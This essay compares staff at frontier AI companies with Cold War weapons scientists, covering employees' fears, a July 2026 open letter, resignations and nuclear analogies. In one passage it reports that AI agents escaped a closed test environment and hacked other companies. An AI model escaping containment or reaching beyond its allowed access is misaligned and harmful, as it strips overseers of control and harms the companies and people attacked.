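Some observers suspect that talk of AI catastrophe is good for business. J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology companies from outside the industry, compares experts who warn about AI with Cold War physicists in *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay about a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson. According to Wilson, the physicists argued publicly for arms control while privately taking money from weapons makers. They supported a "doctrine of development without deployment," which allowed research funding to continue even for weapons they opposed building. Matias wonders whether experts who tell frightening stories about future AI want similar influence and job security. He admits that his own call for independent testing would also create jobs for people like him.

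Sun provides some support for this suspicion. She thinks an executive who cares little about safety might pretend otherwise, because the best researchers want to work for someone who cares. But this would only help with recruiting if the researchers' concern is real. They also express it where it brings them no publicity, in off-the-record conversations with Sun and anonymous interviews with Field and colleagues. In a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers sound more measured in the press than in private. If the fear were mainly marketing, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in the press.

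#### Talking about it at work

Weapons scientists mostly thought alone about the ethics of their work, whereas researchers at frontier AI companies discuss catastrophe with their colleagues. One researcher told Field and colleagues that the company's leaders raise worries about self-improving AI "on their own" and encourage the staff to think about them.

Open discussion of AI's dangers could be healthier than silence, since employees with doubts soon learn that others have them too. It could also socialize employees more effectively. Gusterson argued that Livermore taught its scientists the terms in which to think about their work, and company leaders who start the conversation have a good opportunity to do the same. Employees might then become very good at discussing catastrophic risks but never discuss whether to resign.

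Coxon's experience suggests that a person can believe in a danger for years without feeling it. He said it took time to "fully internalize emotionally" that there was a decent chance of the whole thing going wrong. Gusterson's nightmares about nuclear war stopped while he lived among people at ease with the weapons.

#### Easier to persuade, or harder?

A commenter on Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike thought Anthropic was a good place to hold one because a protester there may meet staff who already accept most of the case and only need to be persuaded to act on it. On this view, AI staff should be easier to persuade than weapons scientists were, because they share the protesters' fear. A protester at Livermore had to convince a physicist that deterrence might fail.

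Fear of AI can also be a reason to stay at an AI company. If AI is extremely dangerous, it matters a great deal that careful people build it, so each new warning makes their presence seem more necessary. An AI researcher who becomes convinced that catastrophe is likely may therefore decide to work harder, whereas a weapons scientist who became convinced that nuclear war was likely would have lost his main defense of his job, which was that the weapons prevented war.

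A researcher who believes AI is dangerous should stay if her work lowers the risk and leave if it raises it. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. She should stay if it would be 10.01 percent without her safety work, and leave if it would be 9.99 percent without her because her work speeds up the race. A higher estimate makes the decision more important but doesn't show whether her work helps. The case for staying is stronger for Hubinger, who looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety methods, than it was for Coxon, who spent three years helping to make models more powerful.

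The evidence so far suggests that shared fear seldom leads people to leave. Before he resigned, Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks, but they stayed. He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted that the race was happening, kept working and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. They had heard the argument from a friend who knew the work, so a protester they didn't know would probably be no more persuasive.

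But their belief made some of them willing to confirm publicly that their employer had no adequate plan, and it helped produce an unusually large appeal from AI staff for government action.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that there was no way to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" AI development once AI systems do much of it.

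The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping." Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on the risk that models will not do what people intend, thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish it was easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder."

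*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes these comments and an early count of the signatures. The percentages are rough because the workforce figures come from LinkedIn and include people who have nothing to do with research.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
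| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Both companies also endorsed the letter, so signing it took little courage at either one and did not defy management. The closest parallel at Livermore, Ray Kidder's request for a study of whether the stockpile needed testing, had no such support from his superiors.

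Most protesters wanted much more than the employees did. Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop, and the rallies of October 2026 demanded a freeze. Trazzi's request was the closest to the employees' position. In September 2025 he asked DeepMind to halt development if its competitors did the same. Like the employees, he accepted that a company might not stop alone, but he wanted the company itself to make a commitment, whereas the employees addressed the government and promised nothing themselves.

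Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, accused the signatories of "softpedaling." He pointed out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but defended it because a vaguer letter could attract people with very different views of the danger. That is a good reason to word a petition vaguely, but it also means that readers can't tell from a signature how worried the signatory was.

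There is little sign that protest prompted the letter. Hundreds of people had marched to the companies' offices on 11 July, but none of the signatories whom Mowshowitz quotes mentions the march. A more obvious influence was OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." The organizers had presumably started collecting signatures before the news broke, so the news may have led more people to sign without being the reason for the letter.

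Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided," urging the companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Their demand was closer to what the demonstrators at OpenAI wanted that March. The employees objected to particular uses of AI and not to building it, so they could sign without questioning their jobs.

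### Resignations and their reasons

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Leike followed in May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Neither is known to have mentioned protesters, and Stop AI held its first blockade that September, after both had left. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years of safety work, and said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development.

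Two more researchers left on Monday, 9 February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic. He wrote to his colleagues that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. In the letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions." His departure is difficult to classify because he gave no specific reason. He wanted work that better reflected his values, but he did not say that Anthropic's work was wrong.

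Zoë Hitzig's reason for resigning was much clearer. She left OpenAI when it introduced advertisements in ChatGPT, after two years of helping to shape its safety policies and the way it built and priced its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she had deep reservations about the company's strategy and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate people, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. Her objection was to a business decision, and she might have stayed if OpenAI had dropped the advertisements.

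Coxon's resignation on 8 September most resembles those of Andreas Toupadakis and Isaac Trotts at Livermore, because he objected to the work itself. He told TIME he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control. He said no single event had led him to resign, though the escape of OpenAI's agents had made the danger seem more plausible. Like Toupadakis, he called on other staff to rethink what they were doing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

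Protesters had hoped to turn employees against their work, but none of these people is known to have named a protest as a reason for leaving. Coxon worked at OpenAI during the blockades of 2024 and 2025, though not necessarily in the buildings affected, and he did not bring up the blockades with TIME. He had already turned against the work when he joined a protest outside Anthropic, two months after he resigned.

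Public opposition may also have helped Coxon reach a larger audience. More than 100 million people saw his announcement, compared with about 6 million for Leike's similar one in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to a backlash against data centers, which local opponents had been blocking or delaying all year. He also suggests that some people paid attention because others already were, in which case the size of the audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right. If Lichtenberg is right about the backlash, protest made people more willing to listen to Coxon, though it did not cause his resignation.

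Resignations of conscience already look more common at AI companies than at Livermore. If Livermore employed 7,500 people for two decades, its three known cases amount to one for every 50,000 years of employment. Coxon's resignation alone is one case among about 5,600 Anthropic employees in a single year. But one case is too few to establish a rate, and resignations at AI companies may also be more likely to become known, because a researcher can announce one to the world in a minute, while Toupadakis and Trotts needed activists to write press releases for them.

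### The bomb as a comparison

AI company staff often compare their technology with the bomb. In his comment on the July letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that improves itself to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction," and Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI with splitting the atom. Altman has talked about the Manhattan Project, and Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons.

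AI company staff who invoke nuclear weapons are comparing their technology with the bomb, or themselves with the people who built the first one. Hardly any of them claim to resemble the Livermore designers of 1982, who had pensions and mortgages and faced demonstrators at the laboratory gate. Gusterson, who studied those designers closely, does not appear to have published a comparison with AI staff.

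The Manhattan Project is the more dramatic precedent, and writers outside the AI companies use it too. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion article published on 4 December, argues from it that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral responsibility. Later weapons scientists are a better guide to how people respond to years of protest, because they had to keep justifying a job that had become routine.

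Others want to drop the comparison. The technology writer Siegler thinks it exaggerates the issue. In Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, an AI researcher complains that some of the analogies fail for technical reasons and that comparing AI companies to the Manhattan Project adds to the confusion. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts one parallel, between an American president's power to launch nuclear weapons alone and an AI company head's power to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But she notes that the harm from AI would come later, through people who misuse it.

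*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier studies, lists private industry's dominant role in AI among the main differences from nuclear weapons, which governments controlled from the start. Livermore's scientists could tell demonstrators that Washington decided what to build. An AI company makes many such decisions itself, so its employees have less excuse to send protesters elsewhere. They may also have more power. Sun thinks so few people can do the companies' research that their personal beliefs shape what the companies build, whereas a government could always hire another contractor to run a weapons laboratory.

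AI is also in daily use, so staff can see it helping people and sometimes, as Coxon did, see it misbehave. Warheads sat unused in silos, and their designers saw nothing from them that would change their minds about deterrence. AI staff's beliefs should therefore be easier to correct, but the catastrophe they fear most would be as unprecedented as a nuclear war, and years of useful service would not rule it out.

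The evidence about weapons scientists covers several decades, and much of it is recollection. The evidence about AI staff covers only a few years, but people recorded most of it at the time. It comes disproportionately from safety researchers, executives and people who had just quit. Coxon had been out of his job for less than three months when Anthropic's shares began trading, and many of the colleagues who agreed with him are presumably still there.
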